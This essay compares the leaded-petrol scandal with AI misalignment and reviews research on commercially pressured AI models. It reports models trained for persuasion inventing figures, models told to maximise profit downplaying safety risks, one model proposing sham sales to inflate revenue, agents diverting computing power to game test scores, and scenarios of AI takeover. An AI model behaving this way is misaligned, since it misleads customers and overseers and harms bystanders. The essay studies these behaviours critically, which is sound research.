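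GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes how the terms changed. At first GM asked only that the Bureau give no reports to the press during the work. By June 1924 the Bureau had to submit its manuscripts to the company for comment. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which the three companies had formed to sell the additive, gained the right to approve anything the Bureau published. Bureau officials wrote "ethyl", the trade name, instead of "lead" in their letters to one another, in case the letters leaked.

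In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and convulse. Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 severely poisoned out of 49 workers, while Kovarik puts the final death toll at seven. A supervisor suggested that the men had gone insane from overwork. Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters to show that it was safe, although he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that the danger of lead building up in the streets was seemingly remote. Critics including Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, pointed out that in its animal tests the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust collect.

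Cumming held a conference in Washington in May 1925. Frank Howard, representing the Ethyl Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God", and he and GM's research chief, Charles Kettering, argued that the industry had no practical substitute. Four months later Howard wrote to Kettering that benzene blends prevented knock at least as well as Ethyl. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly all petrol would contain lead before the public and the government noticed. The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated.

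The committee had about seven months. It studied 252 men, comparing 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with 57 who used ordinary petrol and 61 men who worked in factories with a lot of lead dust. Some of the men had damaged red blood cells, but those who worked with leaded petrol had no outward signs of lead poisoning. The study could detect severe poisoning in adults but not slow harm to children, and leaded petrol had been on sale for barely two years. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were no good grounds for a ban at present. But it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to ask Congress for money to continue the research.

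The government never did the follow-up research. Instead, the industry funded studies by Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl Corporation's medical director and a professor at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe argued that people had always had lead in their bodies, that the body could cope with it, and that it was harmless below a threshold far higher than the levels found in the public. He put that threshold at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. For decades, doctors diagnosed lead poisoning using these figures from industry-funded research.

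The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. While measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, he found that lead from the air, the water and even his own hair was contaminating his samples. He realised that earlier researchers had mistaken this modern contamination for the natural level. In 1965 he argued that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about a thousand times its natural level of lead. If he was right, the presence of lead in everyone's blood was no evidence that it was natural or safe. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, thought it so wrong that the editors should publish it to let others demolish it. Patterson lost his research funding, and oil-industry members of his institute's board pressed his dean to dismiss him. Measurements of Arctic ice and seabed sediments later confirmed his findings.

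In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren and found that those with more lead did worse at school, after allowing for differences in social background. In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, but reviewers cleared him. Reviewers cleared him again after another investigation in 1991, which a law firm that represented the Ethyl Corporation had suggested.

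### The phase-out and the evidence from blood

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three exhaust pollutants by 90%. Lead was not one of them, but GM thought the best way to meet the target was a catalytic converter, which uses platinum to clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins the platinum, so GM, which had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, now needed petrol without lead.

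The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also proposed limiting lead on health grounds in 1972, when few published studies supported such a rule. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, a history of that proposal, describes how hard it was to find scientists who would back it in public. In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages, and the Ethyl Corporation sued. Three judges struck down the rule in 1974, but the full appeals court restored it in 1976, holding that the EPA could act as a precaution without proof of harm. Supporters of leaded petrol had relied on the lack of such proof since the 1920s. Petrol contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead a gallon in 1973, and from 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams.

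Lead levels in children's blood fell as leaded petrol was phased out. Kovarik reports that the average in American children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Even the earlier figure is far below Kehoe's threshold. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, used national surveys that took blood samples from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. They found that 99% of people born in 1976–1980 had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood. Wheeler and Brown (2013), in *Blood Lead Levels in Children Aged 1–5 Years*, calculated that 2.6% of children were at or above that level in the surveys of 2007–2010. Other sources of lead, such as house paint, also declined in these years. But *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 systematic review,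 found that blood lead fell in every country it examined after petrol became lead-free.

McFarland and colleagues also estimated the effect on intelligence. For the years before the surveys began, they inferred children's blood lead from the amount of leaded petrol the country burned. They then used earlier studies of children in several countries to estimate how much IQ falls as blood lead rises. They concluded that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 each. People born in 1966–1970 had lost the most, an average of 5.9 points. That peak depends on inferred blood levels, since nobody had surveyed those children when they were small, and the totals include lead from sources other than petrol. Even if petrol caused only half of the loss, the harm would be enormous for an additive that cost a penny a gallon.

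Other countries took much longer. When the United Nations Environment Programme began its campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, 117 countries still used it, according to its press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Local oil dealers and lead producers resisted the change. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol, in July 2021.

### How much damage other industries do

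Critics of markets chose leaded petrol because it is an extreme example. A fairer test would compare the harm done by every industry with the value of what it produces. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, did this for air pollution in 2002. They used a computer model of how pollutants spread, react and affect health, crops and buildings. For each of about 10,000 sources, they added one ton of a pollutant to the model and calculated the rise in national damage. They multiplied that figure by the tons the source actually emitted.

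They compared the damage with each industry's value added, which is its sales minus its purchases from other industries. The table gives some of their results, in 2000 prices and excluding carbon dioxide.

| Industry or sector | Air-pollution damage ($ billion a year) | Damage per dollar of value added |
|---|---|---|
| Waste incineration | 4.9 | $6.72 |
| Sewage treatment | 2.1 | $4.69 |
| Coal-fired power | 53.4 | $2.20 |
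| Crop production | 15.3 | $0.34 |
| Truck transport | 9.2 | $0.10 |
| All manufacturing | 26.4 | $0.01 |
| Retail trade | 1.7 | less than $0.01 |
| Finance and insurance | 0.0 | less than $0.01 |

The total damage was $184 billion, and coal-fired power stations caused more than a quarter of it. Seven of the roughly 820 industries did damage that exceeded the value they added. For most of the economy, the damage was tiny by comparison. An industry that harms bystanders more than it benefits anyone is therefore unusual, at least for air pollution. The study excluded lead, as well as damage through water, soil or noise.

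Most of the damage is early deaths, so the results depend on the value economists put on a life. The main estimate counts an average worker's death as a $6 million loss and an old person's as less. Coal power's damage falls to 0.8 times its value added if the $6 million is cut to $2 million, and rises to 5.6 times if every death counts as $6 million regardless of age. The ranking of industries hardly changes. The American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of the study warns against concluding that the worst industries should close. If power companies had to pay for the damage, they would pollute less and charge more for electricity, but many customers would still buy it.

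These figures describe an economy after three decades of the Clean Air Act, so the low ratios in the table are not evidence that unregulated industries do little harm. *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy* (Muller, 2019) estimates that air pollution did damage worth roughly 30% of national output just after the Second World War and less than 10% in 2016. The usual statistics overstated progress before the Act, when output grew faster than output minus pollution damage, and understated it afterwards.

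### How well the case fits the analogy

The companies pursued profit, which was a good proxy for the additive's benefit to motorists but did not reflect the harm to anyone's lungs or brain. They also interfered with efforts to correct them, as people fear a misaligned AI would. They bought a veto over government research, denied having alternatives that they discussed in private, and paid for the science that regulators relied on. An AI that learned to satisfy its tests while hiding what it was doing would behave in much the same way.

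The case gives much less support to the idea that competition forces companies to do harm. In 1923 Irénée du Pont, DuPont's head, urged his staff to hurry because every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors, so competition probably made the companies less careful. But GM was rich and on its way to overtaking Ford, and nothing suggests that selling a different additive would have ruined it. The companies that introduced leaded petrol had more freedom than a small refiner in the 1930s, which might have lost customers by refusing to sell it.

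Identifiable people made the decisions, and they understood the danger. Hamilton told Kettering that he was a murderer. A prosecutor opened a grand jury investigation into the Bayway deaths, though it ended without charges. Describing the market as a machine that did this by itself is therefore misleading, because it obscures the fact that Kettering, Midgley and Howard could have acted differently.

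The way leaded petrol ended is also unlike the usual fears about AI. The Ethyl Corporation fought the EPA in court, lost, and obeyed the ruling. It had lawyers and scientists willing to defend its product, but no way to disable the court. It also had less reason to fight to the end than an AI with a fixed goal would have. An AI whose only goal is making paperclips loses everything it values if someone changes that goal. A company that has to give up one profitable product can look for another, as GM did when it turned to catalytic converters.

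Governments share the blame for the delay. Corporate influence explains part of their failure, but the Public Health Service decided against doing its own study in 1922, before the Ethyl Corporation existed. Patterson told a Senate committee in 1966 that health agencies violated their duty when they worked with industry to decide whether the public was in danger. The officials of 1925 had some excuse, because the evidence was unclear and many feared that oil would soon run out. Most public health experts at that year's conference thought it wrong to ban a useful product without proof that it hurt people. Henderson wanted the companies to prove it safe first. If he had prevailed, drivers would have had somewhat less engine power while they waited. Leaded petrol can also persist without private companies. North Korea was still selling it in the 2010s, and in Algeria, the last country to stop,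 the state owned the refineries.

Markets helped remove lead from petrol once the law had changed what was profitable. Carmakers fitted converters to new cars from 1975, and filling stations across the country installed pumps for unleaded petrol. Competition had also produced some useful information in the 1920s. Ford told a member of the Surgeon General's committee about alcohol, and the owner of another car company asked whether the Bureau of Mines existed to benefit the public or GM and Standard Oil, but neither intervention kept lead out of petrol. By 1996 the World Bank estimated that replacing lead would save more than ten times as much in health care as it cost. But the savings went mostly to people who would otherwise have fallen ill, so refiners had little reason to pay for the change until governments required it.

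## AI models rewarded or instructed to pursue profit

The executives who sold leaded petrol knew it was dangerous, and their interest in profit affected what they did with that knowledge. Companies now use AI models to write advertisements and advise managers, so it matters whether pursuing profit affects a model in the same way. This is easier to test on a model than on a company like General Motors, because researchers can run the same situation hundreds of times and change only the reward or the instructions.

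### Training a model on what sells

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign speeches for American congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. The audience was another AI model, GPT-4o mini, playing twenty characters. Each character read two messages and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like.

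El and Zou used two training methods. One trained the model to write more like the messages most characters preferred. The other also trained it to predict the characters' comments, which contained clues about why a message had won. They compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. They used GPT-4o, a more capable model, to check the pitches for deceptive selling and the speeches and posts for figures that did not appear in the source.

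| Setting | Model | Trained on | Contests won against untrained version | Messages flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | Winners | 56.3% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Sales | Llama | Winners and comments | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | Winners | 50.1% | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Sales | Qwen | Winners and comments | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | Winners | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
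| Elections | Llama | Winners and comments | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | Winners | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Elections | Qwen | Winners and comments | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | Winners | 52.8% | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Social media | Llama | Winners and comments | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | Winners | 55.4% | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | Winners and comments | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

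Flagged messages became more common in ten of the twelve cases. The clearest result was for Qwen's social media posts, where training on winners and comments raised the number with invented figures from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. One post gave the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan as 80, when the article said at least 78. Populist language in the speeches also became 6–13% more common. But Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

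The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was by pairing gains and harms from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the one that increased sales by 6.3% raised deception by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs the votes won by Llama with the disinformation written by Qwen.

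Some of the increases are also too small to mean much. The 14% rise is a change from about 23 to 27 deceptive pitches out of 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, its count varied between 18 and 26. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive but sold hardly any better, so some of the change may come from training a model on its own writing rather than from the audience's preferences. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would have helped separate the two effects.

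The results also depend on the audience, which was made up of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced them with profiles that gave only facts such as age, education and income, deceptive selling still rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. Disinformation in the speeches did not rise on average, and three of the four trained models wrote fewer posts with invented figures.

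El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches 56% of the time. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive to real people, but it doesn't show that deception was the reason. No one in the experiment could buy a smartwatch case described as silicone, find that it was something else and return it, so the simulated shoppers were like the customers in Alexander's coffee example, who never learn about the pesticide.

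*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that AI models that bargain more profitably also tend to deceive more, both among models from different companies and among models trained to bargain. Their language stays bland, but they push for deals that leave the other side worse off than if it had made no deal.

### Telling a model to maximise profit

A company can also put commercial pressure on a model without training it, by writing the profit objective into its instructions. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) had eight models review documents for Meridian, a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each document contained a plausible reason for doing nothing about a possible safety problem. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the board needed to be told only about five or more. In another, a shift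 that worked a fifth of the hours had seven of the factory's twelve near misses, which a manager attributed to good reporting. In the last, a bathroom cleaner's eye-irritation score lay on the border of a stricter hazard category.

In some trials, the instructions included a paragraph that said "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability" and warned the model against both raising false alarms and missing serious risks. The models recommended telling the board 74.4% of the time without this paragraph and 60.5% of the time with it. When it was included, the share of reviews in which they accepted the reassuring explanation rose by 6.8 percentage points, and they rated the same facts as less severe.

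The models mentioned the risks in more than 99% of their written reasoning, with or without the profit objective, but the objective changed how they used financial arguments. Without it, 56% of the reasoning included an argument that raising the alarm would save money, for example by avoiding legal claims. With it, this fell to 46%, and the share that used profit to dismiss the risk rose from 24% to 36%. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports something similar in models with performance targets. These models broke rules when they saw no permitted way to reach the target, although they could identify the same actions as unethical afterwards.

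A separate study by So tested other objectives on four models, without the warning about false alarms. The share of reviews that accepted the reassurance rose by 8.3 points with the profit objective and by 9.7 points when the models were told to maximise growth or efficiency. An equally forceful safety objective changed the share by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The study's main results do not cover reports to the board, so they do not show how a safety objective would affect the 13.9-point fall.

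According to So, the models were misaligned rather than obedient, because an obedient model would have become more cautious when told to put safety first. But the models may already have been prioritising safety, in which case the instruction added nothing. Telling them to pursue both profit and safety also raised acceptance of the reassurance, by 6.4 points, though this result is borderline statistically significant. It is better evidence for So's view, because a company that gave this instruction would not expect it to make the model more relaxed about accidents.

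The documents were deliberately ambiguous, so a competent human reviewer could have reached either conclusion. The experiment therefore shows that the profit objective changed the models' judgements, but not that it made them wrong. When the danger was obvious, as with an immediate fire hazard, every model reported it regardless of its objective. But a shift in borderline cases matters if thousands of companies use the same model, because their boards would all hear less about the same kinds of risk.

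With the profit objective, OpenAI's o4-mini accepted the reassurance about 21 points more often, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B hardly changed. In a small follow-up, letting o4-mini reason for longer reduced the effect from about 20 points to 3. The models that hardly changed also came from profit-seeking companies, so a commercial developer can evidently build a model that a profit objective barely affects.

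*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) tested newer models in a simulated coffee trade. AI agents ran two farms, two roasting companies and two shops for 90 days, with instructions to maximise their own profit. The roasters that earned the most were Claude Sonnet 5.5 (about $15,900) and GPT-6 Astra (about $14,400). The experimenters then gave both roasters a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two companies sell goods back and forth at inflated prices, so that each could report more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted.

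Revenue is an easier proxy to cheat on than profit, because these sales add to both companies' revenue without bringing in outside money. The most profitable model was the one that refused, which suggests that a model can be good at making money without being willing to cheat.

### Whether prices would restrain a misaligned AI

These experiments test whether a commercial objective changes a model's behaviour. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter starts with AI agents that are already misaligned and asks whether market prices would restrain them. He is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

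In his model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing power. The agent can use it for the firm's work or divert it to a task the owner does not want, such as getting a high score on a test without writing software that works. The agent values both the firm's profit and the score. Each extra unit diverted adds less to the score than the one before, so the agent diverts power until the profit lost by diverting a little more would offset the gain in score.

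Prices discourage agents from diverting computing power. If agents everywhere divert more of it, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want to hire fewer people. Pinter assumes a fixed number of workers, so wages fall until firms are willing to employ them all. Lower wages make the remaining useful computing power more profitable, which gives each agent a reason to return some computing power to the firm's work.

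But diversion also raises the probability of a disaster that hits every firm at once, such as AI agents damaging computer systems that many firms share. A disaster destroys part of everyone's income but doesn't affect the agents' test scores. The more likely a disaster is, the less an agent can expect to gain from useful work. One agent hardly affects the probability, so each takes it as given.

These two effects can produce more than one equilibrium, which is an amount of diversion that agents both expect and choose. Pinter gives an example with three. The last two columns of the table show what an agent gains from using slightly more computing power for each purpose, in the model's own units. The gains in each row are equal because each agent has balanced one against the other.

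| Computing power diverted | Probability of disaster | Share of profit firms expect to keep | Value of extra useful work before allowing for disaster | Value after allowing for disaster | Value of extra diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When agents divert 87% of the computing power instead of 3%, the remainder becomes about five times as valuable, and this higher price restrains diversion. But firms also expect to keep only 2% of their profit instead of 86%, which matters much more. An economy could settle at either 3% or 87%, depending on what agents expect. It would not stay at 35%, because a small change in expectations would push it towards one of the other two levels.

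The example needs extreme assumptions. A disaster destroys 99% of output, and even the good equilibrium has a 14% chance of one. The result also depends on agents caring as much about their scores after a disaster as before. If a disaster reduced the value of the scores by the same proportion as profits, it would not make diversion more attractive, and the bad equilibrium would disappear.

To get a sense of realistic values, Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, to estimate some of the inputs for an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. With their central estimates, agents divert 1–7% of computing power, the probability of a disaster in a year is 0.1–1.3%, and there is only one equilibrium. These figures are not a forecast, since nobody measured how much computing power real agents divert. The AI models had themselves estimated that agents would divert 1–6.5% if there were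 no risk of disaster, and Pinter's equations added at most 0.13 percentage points to that. In two of the more pessimistic scenarios that the AI models supplied, the probability of a disaster was about 68% and 83%. The calculation therefore shows that mild assumptions lead to a mild outcome, and Pinter presents it as exploratory.

Pinter's conclusions about investment do not rely on those estimates. Firms that buy computing power for AI ignore the extra risk they create for everyone else (an externality). In a version of the model with one industry and fairly weak feedback from risk, they buy too much. But when he adds a second industry, expanding one can make the other's products scarcer and more valuable, which encourages the agents there to do useful work. In his example, a small tax on AI capacity makes people better off if it is applied to one industry and worse off if it is applied to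 the other, so a regulator would need to know which one to tax.

Similarly, if every firm checks its agents' work more, useful production and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the benefit. Pinter finds that firms would do better to pay for the checks by buying slightly less computing power.

### Commercial pressure on the developers

Competition also affects AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers who delay a new model for more safety testing may lose customers to less careful competitors. A model released without enough testing may also harm people who never used it, such as someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work in the long run.

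O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the economy's pursuit of growth makes AI more dangerous. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, whose members want rich countries to pursue wellbeing within environmental limits instead of GDP growth. They think companies competing for profit and speed will neglect safety, and that an AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth would learn to pursue growth itself. A superintelligent AI with that goal might treat people as resources to use up.

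Their main remedy is satisficing, which means meeting several needs well enough without maximising any single measure. They also propose limiting data centres' energy use, putting the main AI laboratories under non-profit ownership, and favouring AI tools over agents that act on their own.

The part of the argument about competition is much stronger than the part about what AI would learn. Companies do not train models to raise GDP, and a company that wants to grow may train its model to be honest because customers prefer it. Experiments by So give O'Neill and colleagues some support, since telling models to maximise growth made them more relaxed about risks. But that was the effect of an instruction, and telling some models from the same growth-oriented economy to maximise profit hardly affected them. Satisficing does not guarantee safety either, because an AI ordered to ensure that everyone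 has enough food could still take drastic steps to be certain of it.

People who admire markets and growth can also expect competition to produce dangerous AI. The reasoning starts with local pollution. If it affects only a few neighbours, they can bargain over it, and if it affects many, a city government can limit it. If the pollution spreads around the world, governments have to cooperate. If the benefits come now and the harm comes decades later, politicians have little reason to act, because voters will not hold them responsible. If experts disagree about whether there will be any harm, even a conscientious government may not know what to do.

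The risk of human extinction from AI has all of these difficulties, and AI could also be enormously profitable. A company that slows down expects others to overtake it, and a researcher who resigns expects someone else to take the job. Everyone involved might prefer less wealth and a lower risk but keep developing AI anyway, which would be a competition trap.

One possible remedy is to let AI companies agree to slow down together, which competition law normally forbids. But each company would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, just as each fish farmer would gain by promising to run a filter and then switching it off. An agreement that held would also be dangerous, because it would give a few companies higher profits and more power.

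How well the trap explains what developers do depends on what their leaders believe. A chief executive who expected the technology to kill everyone would have a strong personal reason to spend less on making it more powerful, even if competitors did not. One who thinks the danger is small sees no sacrifice in racing, and is mistaken rather than trapped if the danger turns out to be large. An agreement could free companies from a trap, but it would not change the mind of an executive who saw no danger.

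### What customers and penalties can correct

Companies also have commercial reasons to make AI safe. A business that uses an unreliable model may lose customers, pay compensation or face fines. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If a chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost.

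In this model, competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. The supplier of the AI model may invest too little, because it has to share the benefits of a safer model with the agencies that use it. A legal minimum standard raises investment, but a very strict one might drive the supplier out of the market.

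Tsoy's result contradicts the claim that competition always reduces safety, but only for a limited class of harms. The model counts accidents only to the extent that they cost the agencies money, so injuries to bystanders who cannot sue have no effect. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training does not make the AI less useful, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The agencies' higher investment may still be too low for the public, because Tsoy compares it with the level that would maximise the industry's profits.

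*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested penalties in a simulated online market where GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a good product, but $6 by passing off a bad one as good. Buyers could see other buyers' ratings, but every seller planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating would no longer matter. In another version, sellers could guarantee a product by putting down a deposit. A buyer who had received a bad product could pay $1 to challenge the seller, who then lost $8, turning the $6 profit into a $2 loss.

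The guarantees reduced the average number of fraudulent sales from 46 to 14. Sellers' total profit rose by about a third because buyers bought more, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. In this market, a penalty made honesty the more profitable choice without a change to the sellers' objective. Guarantees helped much less when the sellers received messages about a price war. Fraudulent sales then averaged 8, compared with 10 when sellers faced only ratings. The platform fixed all prices, so no seller could undercut another, and messages about competition alone were enough to weaken the effect.

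Both studies support the view that markets can reward reliability, but neither records what real customers, insurers or courts have done. They also show why the reply works better for some harms than for others. A buyer in the simulation knew what the seller had promised, could see that the product was bad and could claim the deposit, whereas the child who breathed lead from exhaust fumes could do none of these. No company could put down a large enough deposit to cover an AI disaster on the scale O'Neill and colleagues fear, and such a disaster might leave nobody alive to claim it.

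## Corporations, governments and the argument for AI risk

Fears that AI could kill everyone rest on an argument about what highly capable systems would do. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, tested this argument by replacing "AI" with "corporation". ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something about as bad.) If the reasoning held, corporations would be very likely to ruin the future. They have been large and powerful for centuries without doing so, which suggests that the original argument is mistaken or leaves something out.

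An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something false. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist, because the greatest being anyone can conceive of would be less great if it existed only in the mind. A monk called Gaunilo replied that this would also prove that the greatest conceivable island exists. His reply was good evidence that Anselm had made a mistake, but it did not identify the mistake. Grace's test likewise does not identify which premise the argument for AI risk is missing, and much depends on which one it is.

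### Swapping corporations for AI

The basic case, as Grace outlines it, starts from the claim that any superhuman AI (one somewhat more capable than the most capable human) will probably be goal-directed, meaning that it will choose its actions for their effect on some outcome. The second claim is that the outcomes these systems aim for would probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. The third is that if most such systems have goals like that, the future will very likely be bad.

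One reason to expect goal-directed AI is that it would be useful, because an owner could name an outcome and leave the system to work out how to achieve it. Shareholders want much the same from a company, since few of them wish to approve every purchase. Another reason is that a system with conflicting preferences wastes effort and can gain by making them consistent. For example, a phone company might spend $100 to attract each new customer while forbidding its staff to spend $10 to keep an old one, and it would make more money if it noticed the inconsistency. A third reason, that training may produce goal-directed AI by accident, does not apply to companies, but Grace does not think it is necessary to the argument.

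The basic case gives several reasons to expect AI systems to have bad goals. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, and instrumental convergence gives a system with almost any goal a reason to acquire money and power. Some goals are also useful at first and disastrous later. Grace's example is an AI told to maximise a company's revenue, which might serve the company well until the AI had enough influence to harm society openly. With little change, the example also applies to the company itself. Even if people found a good goal, they might fail to give it to the system, much as boards can struggle to make self-interested executives pursue the company's goals.

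Finally, the basic case for AI risk describes two ways such systems might take control. They might destroy humanity quickly, with weapons or strategies no human could devise, or gradually accumulate resources until people no longer had much say. Large companies can also do things no individual can, and many have more money than almost anyone.

Grace accepts that this altered argument identifies real problems. Companies seek power, and their goals differ from the public's. But the goals overlap enough that many people are glad companies exist, and other organisations can keep the problems more or less under control. She suggests that a world with advanced AI might be similar. She anticipates the obvious replies that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, are not clever enough, or do not pursue their goals consistently enough. She says that anyone who gives one of these replies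 has to add it to the argument for AI risk and show that AI is different.

The history of corporations cannot settle the matter alone, because if a corporation had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study that history. But people would survive a less complete disaster, so if corporations had a strong tendency to destroy humanity, there should be cases in which one came close. Even leaded petrol did not come close. After going through all her objections, Grace still thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

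### What a corporation cannot do

Defenders of the basic case reply that corporations are superhuman only at certain kinds of work. Boeing can design a better airliner than any single engineer could, because it divides the job among specialists in engines, wings and electronics. Strategy is harder to divide. If Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have hired the best player available, but its other employees would hardly have made that player stronger. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against thousands of people who voted on each move, and he won.

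A company can also ask all its staff for ideas and pick the best, but the benefit of asking more people soon shrinks. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average score of 100, and about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. The best of 10 ideas will score 131 on average, the best of 100 will score 150, and the best of 1,000 will score 165, so asking 900 more people adds only 15 points. The real benefit is smaller still, because colleagues tend to think alike and somebody has to recognise the best idea. When the AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016, one of its most important moves looked like a mistake to expert commentators, so a committee of experts would probably have rejected it.

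Companies can do a great deal of work at once, but they react slowly. A thousand clerks can add up a long list of numbers much faster than one clerk. But if a decision has to go through a manager, a lawyer and a board, it will take at least as long as the slowest of them. This gives governments time to respond. An AI might handle as much work as a large company and also react faster than any person. A company can hire and reorganise people but cannot redesign their brains, whereas an AI might redesign the software it runs on and then use the improved version to make further improvements.

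These differences suggest that the argument may be missing a premise, namely that AI will be a better strategist than any human, react faster than human institutions and improve its own mind. With this premise, the argument no longer applies to corporations and so no longer proves too much. But it needs evidence that such abilities bring power, and Grace gives several reasons for doubt. Most human power comes from knowledge and tools that people have shared and built up over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace also cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500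 a year more than people of average intelligence.

The comparison with von Neumann is reassuring about a single AI slightly cleverer than he was but, as Grace recognises, much less so about millions of such AIs working together. She says that AI systems with the combined abilities of a million civilisations could probably take over the world, and she expects AI to be good at absorbing what people have written and at coordinating. The risk then depends on how much of that work AI systems would devote to goals of their own.

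### The people inside

The separate interests of a company's employees and shareholders also limit what it will do. A company might profit from the murder of a rival's chief executive, but whoever arranged it would risk prison while the shareholders collected most of the profit. The staff of even the most ruthless tobacco company would not carry out a plan to kill everyone, because they would die too. If an AI ran as a million copies of one program, perhaps none of the copies would have a reason to refuse. A second way to repair the argument is therefore to add that an AI's parts would all serve the same goal.

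Human staff are a safeguard against plans that would clearly kill or disgust them, which would explain why no company has tried to exterminate humanity. But they are a weak safeguard against gradual harm to strangers. The people who sold leaded petrol carried on for decades, although they breathed the same air as their customers.

It is also uncertain whether AI will pursue its goals more single-mindedly than companies do. Grace imagines a series of thermostats that go to increasing lengths to control a room's temperature. An ordinary one switches on the heating, a more capable one also opens the windows, and an extreme one might influence the culture and build a mining empire to keep the room at exactly 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a system that pushes towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. People and companies are pseudo-agents, and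 AI might be too. An AI that ran Walmart could make plans and forecast sales, like a person trying to make the company profitable, without ever considering whether to take over the world.

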